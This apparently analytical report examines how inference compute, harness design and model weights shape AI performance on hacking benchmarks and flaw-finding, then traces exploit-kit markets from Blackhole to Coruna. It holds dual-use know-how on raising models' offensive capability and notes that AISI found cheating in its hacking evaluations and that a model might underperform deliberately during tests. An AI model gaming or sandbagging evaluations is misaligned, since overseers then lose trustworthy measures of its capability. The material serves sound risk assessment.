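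The five benchmarks cover software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic questions, but not hacking. For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused older data, collected in a very similar way but outside the controlled design. These data cover five models on The Last Ones and ten models on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, exercises in which the attacker breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text.

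The gain from extra tokens varied widely by benchmark. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models work on real software projects, nearly doubling a budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, all six models had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million.

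AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. One result from the controlled experiment supports this. On a set of difficult academic questions, letting the model answer repeatedly raised success by 25 points when the harness provided feedback on whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 without that feedback. Laboratory work often lacks the immediate feedback that hacking provides, so extra tokens are probably much less useful to somebody trying to make a pathogen.

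It is less clear whether more tokens always help on The Last Ones. The seven-model study found no plateau up to 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as having levelled off when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point, and two of their five models met that definition. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached steps it could not do, while the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average. According to AISI, the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

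### Newer models get more from a large budget

Until late 2025, larger token budgets did little to improve models' results on hacking tasks. Models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and planned badly over long tasks, so they mostly kept failing when they ran for longer. AISI dates the change to models released around November 2025, which could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens.

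McFadyen and colleagues further divide the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models did better on all three, with the gains in reach and reliability concentrated on the harder tasks. Efficiency improved less consistently elsewhere, so newer models mostly solve more tasks, and solve them more often, but not always with fewer tokens. Despite the average gains, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

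Long tasks need large token budgets. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew nearly in proportion to human time. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model that AISI had tested by then completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Neither GPT-4o nor Opus 4.6 therefore had much chance of finishing it with 10 million, although comparing them at that budget was fair to both.

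The same problem affects the best-known summary of progress, the time horizon. AISI defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes at a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

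AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthens the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, and makes the upward trend over the past year about 60% steeper. Testing only at the smaller budget would show steady progress but miss a good part of it.

These estimates are shaky for the longest tasks. When AISI published its doubling times, only six tasks in its collection took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12, so a 14-hour horizon would be longer than any task in the collection. AISI had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, using different tasks. This fits AISI's view, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*,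 that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer could produce a model that is good at hacking without training it to hack.

### How far these tests isolate the model

Holding the harness fixed shows the model's effect only in that harness. AISI keeps its harness simple, which makes results comparable across models, and accepts that stronger harnesses would get more out of them. A stronger harness might narrow the gap between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 by supplying the planning and record-keeping that weak models lack, or widen it because strong models make better use of good tools. Tests in one harness cannot show which would happen.

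The gains from inference compute also depend on the harness. The smallest context window among McFadyen and colleagues' six models was 200,000 tokens, and their harness began summarising at 130,000. Without summarising, a run has to stop when its record fills the context window, even if there is money left. If the harness were better at choosing what to keep and what to discard, the same model might get further on the same budget.

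AISI says it cannot precisely quantify how much harness design and model capability each contribute. Its argument for crediting the model with a good deal of the gain is reasonable, since newer models got more from the extra tokens than older models did in the same type of harness. This comparison shows a difference between models, but it cannot determine what share of the gain came from the model, for the same reason that the hypothetical 80 points in the previous section had no single correct division.

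Developers also usually change several things about a model between generations, including the amount of training compute, the training data and the later training methods. Testing the finished model cannot separate their effects. AISI treats the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview as iterations of one model, yet the newer one completed twice as many attacks on The Last Ones and solved a range that the older one had failed to solve. Evidence that the weights matter therefore does not by itself show that the amount of training compute matters.

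Some of the scores may be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and a model that reaches the goal through a loophole in the test has not necessarily shown the skill being tested. Other scores are probably too low. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a range that a model always solves cannot measure how much more the model could do.

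The larger doubt is whether a model could attack a well-defended network. The Last Ones has no defenders and few of the protective tools that real companies use, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. For that reason, AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy had stronger controls but nobody who could respond to an intruder.

The risk of detection affects inference compute more than the choice of model. An attacker can search a downloaded program for flaws in private, where a thousand failed runs cost only money. Inside someone else's network, a 15-hour run gives the security team 15 hours to notice it, and the owners may change the passwords before a second attempt. The logarithmic relation comes from tests that don't penalize noise or failure, so it probably overstates how much an attacker would gain from using more tokens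 on a defended network. AISI intends to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, which would allow it to measure the difference.

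## The software around the model, with the model held fixed

Experiments can also hold the model's weights fixed and vary the harness around them. The harness's share of the score in these tests ranges from almost none to almost all. One reason is that a harness does several jobs, and models need far more help with some than with others.

### What a harness does in a search for flaws

A large program can have hundreds of thousands of files, far more than a model can read at once, so something has to choose where to look. Ordinary software can do part of this. A pattern matcher can list every place where the program calls a function that programmers often misuse, and a static analyser, which examines code without running it, can trace which of those places receive data from outside the program. Anthropic instead had the model, Mythos Preview, rate each file.

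The next step is to propose a flaw, a specific claim that a certain line will misbehave on a certain kind of input. Conventional tools can propose only the kinds of flaw that somebody has already written rules for. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) counts this step among those that used to need a human expert and that AI agents can now take on.

The harness tests the claim by running the program on input meant to trigger the flaw. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs, can produce such input without any AI. An error detector then stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. The detector rejects false alarms well because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement, but it catches only certain errors. If a flaw lets one customer read another customer's files, for example, the program doesn't crash, so somebody has to define beforehand what counts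 as a violation. Experts need a long time to write such definitions and the small programs that connect a fuzzer to its target, but agents can now write many of them too.

The harness also has to record what has been tried and select the next step. In an article for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the security engineer Niels Provos describes a workflow in which a coordinating agent reads only a journal of the investigation so far, not the target's code, and chooses which specialised agent to run next. Each agent starts with an empty context window and loads what it needs from files, so a long search doesn't have to fit into a single context window.

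A fuzzer can find flaws without AI, so when a system combines a fuzzer with a model, it is easy to credit the model with the fuzzer's work. The survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report the two contributions separately.

### Nine planted flaws

Riegler and colleagues tested a pipeline built around a 1.2-billion-parameter model on nine planted flaws. The full pipeline found all nine, but the model triggered none without the handmade parts. In the first phase, copies of the model, each with its own role, read the source code while a pattern matcher searched it. A fuzzer then attacked the compiled program, starting from handwritten inputs. The run took about four minutes on a laptop.

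For the comparison, the team also switched off a step that corrected the model's labels. The model then identified two flawed lines but named the right type of flaw for only one. Some of its test inputs contained placeholder text instead of data.

The team had developed the pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws, and it caught the last one only after they added a search for a particular kind of multiplication. An earlier version scored 100% because it read the answers from comments in the code, a mistake the team found and corrected. They tested one program and never varied the size of the model, so they cannot say whether a larger model would have closed the gap without the handmade parts, and they do not claim that systems matter more than models.

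Conventional tools found nearly all the flaws that the full pipeline found, so this result is weak evidence that a harness can make a small model good at finding flaws. It is better evidence that a test score can seem to reflect a model's ability when the model contributed almost nothing.

### Small models and Anthropic's showcase flaws

AISLE's tests instead used small models with no harness. Fort gave eight models only the flawed function from FreeBSD, explained what it was for, and asked each in a single request to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

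The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, because it depends on how a computer compares numbers that have grown too large for their storage. One small open-weight model produced a complete explanation of it, and a second came close. Another, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort calls the models' ability "jagged", because their ranking changes from task to task.

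Fort partly accepts the objection that AISLE had already picked out the suspicious code. He concedes that the results are an upper bound on how well these models would search a whole program, and that some prompts contained hints. He argues, however, that a well-designed harness would give the model isolated code like this anyway. That is plausible, but the tests included no such harness, so they cannot show that one would have picked out the right function.

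A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* points to the false alarms: the six models that AISLE tested on the repaired FreeBSD function reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. To see what this would mean in a full search, let r be the share of functions that contain a flaw, s the chance that the model flags a flawed function, and f the chance that it flags a sound one. The share of alarms that are real is then

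rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

Suppose one function in a thousand has a flaw and the model never misses one. With f at 12/18, a scan of 100,000 functions would produce 100 real alarms and 66,600 false ones. Most sound code looks less like a flaw than the repaired function does, so the actual false-alarm rate is probably much lower. Even at 5%, the scan would produce about 5,000 false alarms along with the 100 real ones. If the harness then tested every alarm, kept the real ones and rejected 999 in 1,000 of the false ones, about five false alarms would remain. Fort similarly concludes that the false alarms make a system around the model essential.

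Nobody carried out an attack in these tests, but Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, which leaves little room for the attacker's code. Mythos Preview had solved this problem by delivering its code in pieces. None of the small models proposed this, though several suggested other workarounds, which AISLE did not try. Fort accepts that the strongest models may differ from the rest in this kind of invention, but expects the gap to narrow if the smaller models get tools.

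AISLE also sells the kind of system that Fort considers decisive, and in its promotional article *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* it uses the eight-model result to argue that the biggest models do not power the best security products. The company's record is better evidence for its system than the test is. Fort counts more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects, and Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits AISLE with six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. But AISLE used many models for this work, including Anthropic's, so we can't infer from the record how well a small model would have done.

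Provos, who had added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, came closer to a full test. An early version of his workflow with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 found the flaw by reading the code but could not trigger it. He then steered the stronger Opus 4.6 by hand until it crashed a running system. He knew what he was looking for, so this was a replication rather than a discovery.

Later runs did discover new flaws. After improving the workflow, Provos replaced Anthropic's models with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and changed nothing else. In a library he had not searched before, GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw and built a test that confirmed it. It used about 27 million tokens per run, compared with about 10 million for Opus and Sonnet, but its tokens are cheaper. A run cost about $30, roughly the same as with Sonnet, compared with $150 for Opus. More inference compute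 therefore made up for some of the difference between models, though Provos did not run them all on the same target.

A smaller version of the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow at all, and for the difficult analysis of how serious the new flaw was, Provos went back to a stronger model, Opus 4.7, and guided it himself. He concludes that a harness needs a model with some minimum level of capability, and that some open-weight models are now good enough. The Decoder describes another replication, in which Vidoc Security used the open coding agent OpenCode, but it ran on GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, so it provides little evidence about small models.

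### Letting software design the harness

People usually improve a harness by reading the records of failed runs, changing something and trying again. Aktagon's *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes AgentFlow, a system that automates that loop. It is meant for targets that overwhelm a single agent because their output exceeds its context window and the model loses track of its earlier analysis.

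AgentFlow represents each harness as a graph of the agents and how they work together. An optimiser proposes a change to the graph and runs the new harness. It then uses records of which parts of the target program ran, what the error detector reported and what each agent did to propose the next change. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

This search raised the success rate of Opus 4.6 from 35.2% to 84.3% on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The gain came in three phases of 28.8, 15.8 and 4.5 percentage points. AgentFlow then found ten zero-days in Google's Chrome browser using Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time. According to Riegler and colleagues, Google confirmed all ten, and two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer.

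The Chrome search ran on 192 GPUs (the chips used for AI) for seven days, or about 32,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $65,000, more than three times what Anthropic spent on its thousand runs over OpenBSD. A well-funded criminal group could afford that, but the system does not make the work easy for an amateur.

The rise from 35% to 84% probably overstates what better design can add. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Opus 4.6 in a fairly plain harness on a corrected version of what appears to be the same benchmark, and it solved 69.9% of the tasks. The corrections changed 28 of the 89 tasks, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but AgentFlow seems to have started from a poor harness. When they gave the model five independent attempts at each task in the same plain harness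 and used the benchmark's own tests to pick a successful one, it scored 84.8%. A different automatic search, with a similar budget, produced a harness that scored 73.0%, and such harnesses brought no gain on average on tasks held back from the search.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, worked out a way to divide such gains:

gain = overfitting + extra inference compute + remainder.

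To measure overfitting, they remove any shortcuts from the new harness that work only on that benchmark and see how far the score falls. To measure the effect of extra compute, they give the original harness as much inference compute as the new one uses. The remainder is the most that could be a general improvement, since they may have missed some shortcuts. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%, which leaves at most 32%. In one extreme case, a model with 0.8 billion parameters had to do chores in a simulated household. The search expanded its harness from 66 lines to 503 and reached 100% success, but the finished harness was an ordinary program that had the answers written into it and never called the model.

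None of these tasks involved hacking, and overfitting matters less to an attacker than to a tester. A harness that works only on Chrome is a bad measure of a model's general ability, but it is what someone who wants to break into Chrome needs. The ten flaws were also unknown beforehand, so no search could have copied the answers. But we can't credit the design for finding them without knowing how many Kimi K2.5 would have found in a plain harness with the same 32,000 chip-hours.

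Automatic search may also suit this kind of work better than short tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that adapting the harness did help in long, unfamiliar games with detailed feedback, where it beat repeated attempts by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another. Searching a large program for flaws shares some of these features.

### One model in several harnesses

Harnesses written by people also vary widely in performance. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one mid-level model in five harnesses on 33 capture-the-flag challenges. The worst harness solved 7 and the two best solved 15 each, though one of the two best cost $5,122 to run and the other $1,713. The worst harness also stopped each run at $10 or 100 turns, so it may have solved fewer challenges partly because it used less inference compute.

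The harnesses did not all solve the same challenges. Four of them together solved 17, and 19 when they could share findings during the run. That difference of two could easily be chance, and the lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model and two of the five harnesses. Still, the result suggests that an attacker with one fixed model could gain something by running it in several harnesses at once.

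Specialised harnesses seem to help most where one discovery depends on another. *ChainAgent* (2026) presents a harness that searches PHP web applications for flaws an attacker can combine. When both ran on the model DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the harness found 136 real flaws and OpenAI's general coding agent Codex found 58. The difference was smaller with Qwen-3.8-Flash, so the value of the harness depended on the model inside it. Even with a better model, GPT-5.4, Codex identified only 13% of the components that would let an attacker reach the goal.

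*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) studies agents that look for flaws in commercial programs whose source code is not public. General agents were almost as good as specialised ones at finding flaws, but struggled to prove that the flaws were real. Once they had tools for exploring the programs and watching them run, they became competitive at that too. The tools took 8,700 lines of code, and the specialised agent took another 19,900. The project has found 39 zero-days in Windows services and drivers and earned $203,000 in rewards, so a harness like this can pay for itself.

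### Additions that brought little

Some parts of a harness are only text, such as written procedures for carrying out a task. In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) analysed 180 runs in which Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 hacking challenges with the same tools but different amounts of written guidance. The model succeeded in 77.8% of runs with almost no guidance and in 86.7% with the fullest set, which was about 60 times as long. The 8.9-point difference is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a 7-point loss to a 25-point gain, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

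Chacko and colleagues suggest that feedback makes the guidance redundant, because a model that gets a clear result within seconds of each command can correct itself without advance warning. They point to another benchmark, where written procedures added 51.9 points on healthcare tasks but only 4.5 on software engineering tasks. They also acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that a model already passing 78% of the time has little room to improve. Extra guidance can even hurt. In one challenge, the fullest set steered the model towards an unsuitable technique picked up from earlier cases, and the model succeeded once in three tries, compared with twice with a shorter set.

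Removing tools can also make surprisingly little difference to success rates. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries and the European Commission tested two unnamed models on two sets of hacking challenges. The models had two main tools, one for running system commands and one for running short Python programs. When the testers removed one of them, success fell somewhat, more for one model than for the other, but token use rose steeply. On one set of challenges, removing the Python tool multiplied token use by about 13 for one model and 120 for the other.

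The models could still work without one of the tools because the two are close substitutes. Both programs were still installed on the machine, so a model without the Python tool could start Python with a system command, and a model without the command tool could run system commands from Python. The test therefore did not measure what would happen without either. Seah and colleagues propose removing the programs themselves next time. They also tried prompts that asked the models to reason in steps or gave them a worked example, and these lowered the success rate on both sets of challenges.

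### Playbooks for weaker models

Written guidance helps much more when the search is longer and less structured. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoHunt, a system that teaches itself how to look for flaws. One agent searches a program with a known flaw, an evaluator compares its findings with the right answer, and a third agent revises a written "playbook" to address the mistakes. The playbook starts empty. After the system had worked through cases from 813 published security notices, the playbook was about 1,600 lines long when GPT-5.4 did the searching and 2,200 when GLM 5.1 did. Most of it covers particular types of flaw, including how to find and confirm them. A much shorter part sets out the workflow, such as which parts of a program to check first and when to stop.

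The team then tested the playbooks on 371 newer cases and also gave slightly adapted versions to two weaker open-weight models. A search succeeded if it found the particular flaw named in the notice.

| Model | No playbook | GPT-5.4's playbook | GLM 5.1's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 23 | not tested |
| GLM 5.1 | 36 | not tested | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 7 | 17 |

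The counts are low partly because they exclude other real flaws in the same programs. Even so, the model that did best without help gained the least, and the weaker Qwen model, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, found four times as many targets as before. Qwen3.6-27B using GLM 5.1's playbook matched GPT-5.4 using its own playbook, but found fewer flaws than GLM 5.1 did without one.

GPT-5.4's playbook tells the model to concentrate on a few parts of the program and drop anything it cannot prove. None of the 25 other findings checked from GPT-5.4's runs with this playbook was a false alarm, compared with about 29% of those checked from runs without it. GLM 5.1's playbook tells the model more than thirty times to list everything or keep looking. It worked better for the weaker models, probably because it left them fewer decisions. But telling a weak model to check its work does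 not necessarily make it able to, and about 65% of the smaller Qwen model's other findings were still false in a sample of 26.

These results conflict less with those of Chacko and colleagues than they appear to. A capture-the-flag challenge ends when the model finds the hidden text, which gives it a clear signal of success. An open search of someone else's program has no such signal, and the models were failing more than 90% of the time, so advice had plenty of room to improve their results. The team produced each playbook only once because of the cost, so another attempt could give a noticeably different result.

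### Do stronger models need less harness?

Stronger models seem to need less instruction. GLM 5.1 did nearly as well without a playbook as with one. In Ding and colleagues' tests on real software problems, an automatically improved harness added 27 points to a model with 4 billion parameters, 8 points to a newer one with 27 billion, and nothing to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, although the last result came from a different search method. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-level model because they expected a stronger one to shrink the differences between harnesses. Anthropic needed only a one-paragraph prompt for Mythos Preview.

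But training can't let a model observe what a program does without running it. In a general harness, GPT-5.4 still did badly at chained flaws, and agents without a way to inspect closed-source programs could identify possible flaws but not confirm them. The parts of a harness that run code, report errors and keep information through a long search therefore seem likely to stay useful longer than the parts that give advice. A strong model can increasingly build these parts itself, as GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's hardest range, but it can't supply its own machine, access to the target or budget.

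A stronger model may also gain from a harness that was useless to its predecessor, because it can attempt harder work. The small Qwen 3.5 model could not follow Provos's workflow, so it got nothing from it, while GLM 5.1 used the workflow to find a new flaw. A harness probably adds most to a model that can nearly do a task, and less to one far below or above that level.

### The elicitation gap

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it in some harness h₀. Other people will later run it in harnesses of their own. If S(m, h) is the success rate of model m in harness h, the elicitation gap is

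gap = max S(m, h) − S(m, h₀),

where the maximum covers every harness that outsiders can build and afford. A developer's test gives a lower bound on what the model can do, as Riegler and colleagues stress, and nobody can measure the gap in advance because nobody knows the best harness that others will build. Fine-tuning, larger budgets and cleverer prompts can widen it further, and a model might also hold back on purpose during a test.

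The gap depends heavily on how hard the developer tries. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 only in AgentFlow's starting harness would have reported 35%, 49 points below what AgentFlow later reached. The plain harness of Wang, Zhu and colleagues would have raised that to 70%, and also allowing five attempts would have raised it to about 85%, leaving almost no gap to AgentFlow's result. Developers can therefore close much of the gap with little effort by using a decent harness and a realistic number of attempts, at least on tasks where a program can check the answer.

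Riegler and colleagues admit that the gap weakens their own criticism of restrictions on single models. If a developer cannot know what others will get out of a model, limiting access is a sensible precaution. The same uncertainty means a model can pass the developer's tests and still be dangerous in someone else's harness. The developer of an open-weight model has to find out about such dangers before release, because it cannot control the model afterwards.

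The gap can also grow while the weights stay the same. EvoHunt's playbooks are text files, and anyone who has one can load it into a model already on their computer. The smaller Qwen model's weights were the same when it found four of the target flaws and when it found 17.

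## Exploit kits and the trade in ready-made attack tools

Criminals have sold exploit kits since at least 2006, long before anyone could load an attack playbook into a language model. These kits let people run exploits they could not have written. The early kits contained no AI, so they show how much of an attack's power a tool can supply without a model.

### How a kit separates writing an exploit from using it

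In *Manufacturing Compromise*, Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012) traced attacks that began at about 77,000 malicious web addresses. Such an attack starts when someone opens a web page, usually a legitimate one that criminals have tampered with. The page sends the visitor's browser through a series of other pages to a server that holds the exploit kit. The kit checks the visitor's browser, operating system and plug-ins and picks an exploit to match. If the visitor has not installed the fix for the flaw it targets, the exploit takes control of the computer and installs a program chosen by the kit's customer.

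An exploit kit's author has to understand browser vulnerabilities but doesn't have to find victims or make money from them. The customer needs visitors and malware, and can buy both. Malwarebytes' *Tools of the Trade* describes kits with a simple web page where customers could log in to see their current victims and statistics. Some kits came with a paid period of support and updates.

### Who earns what

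A licence to run the Phoenix kit on one web domain cost $400 in November 2009 and at least $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole's developer instead rented out servers with the kit already installed. Blackhole was the most popular kit that Grier and colleagues found, and the rent ranged from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, including new exploits as they became available. Other businesses bought and sold web traffic. One paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits and sent those visitors to Blackhole servers.

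These prices allow a rough estimate of what a break-in cost. If each visit costs c, a share s of visits ends in an infection, and the customer pays rent R for a month with N visits, then

cost per infected computer = c/s + R/(sN).

Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that 9 to 14% of visits led to an infection. At a 10% success rate, a customer who rented the kit for $500 and bought a million visits at $3 per thousand would pay 3.5 cents per infected computer. Real customers probably paid somewhat more, since $3 is what the middleman paid for the visits, not what it charged.

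Some criminals sold access to compromised computers. The most common program in the browser attacks that Grier and colleagues studied was a dropper, which its operators use to install other people's malicious software for a fee. Their customers don't need an exploit or a kit of their own.

Exploits for well-defended products are sold in a more expensive market, where the main customers are governments. Tenable's *A Look at the Vulnerability-to-Exploit Supply Chain* divides the trade into producers, who find flaws and write exploits; suppliers, who broker them; service providers, who build them into products; and consumers, who use them. One American criminal case involved Peter Williams, who was general manager of Trenchant, the division of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools. According to the US Justice Department, Williams stole software that included at least eight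 exploit components, which the company meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian broker.

The thefts earned Williams $1.3 million over three years, according to Lawfare, and cost the company an estimated $35 million, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). A thief does not have to recover the cost of the research, and so can sell an exploit for much less than it cost to develop. Theft is therefore one way for expensive tools to reach people who could never have paid to develop them.

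### Blackhole and its rivals

In the 2012 data, just over 47% of the web domains where an attack began led to a recognisable exploit kit, including 28% that led to Blackhole. The true share leading to kits may be higher, because most of the other domains led straight to a malicious program, with no sign of what had delivered it. Grier and colleagues identified 32 families of malicious software that spread through browser attacks. Most servers running a kit installed only one family, but Blackhole servers as a group installed the widest variety, which is consistent with many customers renting the same product.

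A few skilled authors could therefore equip a large number of criminals. Shutting down servers did not stop the attackers, who kept moving to new domains. The domains that hosted exploits stayed active for a median of only 2.5 hours. By January 2013, Blackhole's author was rich enough to buy custom exploits for a second, more expensive kit (Krebs, 2013, *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree*). Russian police arrested him that October. Rival kits such as Angler took over much of the market, which fits Grier and colleagues' earlier warning that many others could replace any kit that disappeared.

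The loss of a common target probably hurt the trade more than the arrest did. According to Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016), kits attacked Adobe Flash, a browser plug-in for video and animation, more often than any other software. More than a billion systems had Flash. Trend Micro lists three rival kits that used the same Flash flaw, so a single fix could damage several competing products. Browser makers then phased Flash out altogether.

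### EternalBlue

Exploits can also spread without a seller. EternalBlue attacked a flaw in Windows' network file sharing and needed no action from the victim. Former officials have said the US National Security Agency developed it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix.

On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread between computers. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries, and many British hospitals had to cancel appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. The attackers had an exploit that few groups could have written, but they collected only about $140,000 in ransom. The code could not reliably match payments to victims, and a researcher stopped the main outbreak by registering a web domain that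 the program checked before running.

NotPetya, which both governments attributed to the Russian military, followed on 27 June. It got into companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread using EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, along with passwords it collected from infected machines. Stolen passwords work even on patched computers, so one unpatched machine could endanger a whole network. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

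WannaCry and NotPetya used the same leaked exploit, which explains how both could spread so fast and why WannaCry could do so much damage despite its poor design. The exploit does not explain why their results differed. NotPetya also had better ways to get into networks and other ways to spread.

### Coruna

The best-documented recent case is a kit for breaking into iPhones, which its developers called Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (3 March 2026) traces its use by three very different users. The kit contains 23 exploits, which combine into five complete chains. Attackers need a chain because a modern phone has several layers of defence. One exploit runs the attacker's code inside the browser, another breaks out of the browser's sandbox, and others take over the core of the operating system and get past its remaining protections. The kit identifies the phone's model and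 software version and selects the exploits that fit. It covers iOS versions from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023).

Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer, Google found the same framework and exploits hidden in many compromised Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial suppliers. A suspected Russian espionage group was using them to attack only selected iPhone users in a particular place.

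At the end of the year, the kit turned up on a very large set of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. A criminal group operating from China was using it to attack iPhone users who visited the sites, wherever they were. On one site the group had mistakenly installed a testing version, which let investigators read the exploits and their internal names.

After a break-in, the criminals installed a program that searched pictures for QR codes and notes for phrases such as "bank account", and could load modules aimed at 18 cryptocurrency apps. It looked nothing like a surveillance company's work. Its internal messages were in Chinese, and Google suspected from the style of some comments that a language model had written them. The exploits, by contrast, had thorough documentation in native English. If Google is right, AI helped write a data-stealing program that many programmers could have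 written, while the rare skill came from whoever had built the kit.

iVerify, a company that sells phone security, estimates that the kit took millions of dollars to develop. In remarks to WIRED that Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, quotes, its co-founder Rocky Cole added that the code resembles tools publicly linked to the US government. Kaspersky's *Coruna* adds technical evidence about how the kit grew. In 2023 the company had found a spying campaign against iPhones on its own office network, and one of Coruna's five exploits for the core of iOS is an updated version of one from that campaign. All five come from the same source code, and the developers wrote at least two of them after Kaspersky had exposed the campaign. Kaspersky concludes that one design lies behind the whole kit and that nobody assembled it from separate finds.

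### What nobody has established about its spread

Google says it is unclear how Coruna passed from one user to the next, though it sees signs of "an active market" for second-hand exploits. Resale would explain the transfers, but so would theft, a leak or copying from a live attack. Some of the attackers' links still worked when Google published its report, and Kaspersky used them to collect and decrypt every component. A capable group that found the kit earlier could perhaps have copied it the same way.

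Coruna's origin is only slightly clearer. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Williams, who ran Trenchant, sold its tools to a Russian broker, but ClearanceJobs (2026) notes that it remains unclear which ones, and no public evidence shows that Coruna was among them. Nobody has published whether any of the three users paid for Coruna, or how much.

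Coruna spread beyond its third user. DarkSword, a newer kit for iOS 18.4 to 18.7, became public when its code appeared on the software-sharing site GitHub, apparently by accident. By August 2026, seven or eight independent groups were using it, according to *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub* (Antipov, 2026). *DarkSword/Coruna Open Directory Finding Report* (Lake, 2026) describes an openly accessible server that held both kits.

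Members of one operation now using the kits need to know little about exploits. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, linked more than 480 advertising domains to this criminal operation, which buys online ads and attacks the iPhones of people who tap on them. The operators did not write the kits, but they are good at buying ads, hiding their pages from inspectors and directing each phone to the right exploits. Their accounting system credits every stolen cryptocurrency wallet to the campaign that brought in the victim. *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that other criminals buy expired web domains that legitimate sites still load, and sell the resulting traffic. Grier and colleagues described this division of labour in 2012, but in this case the exploits probably came from governments' suppliers.

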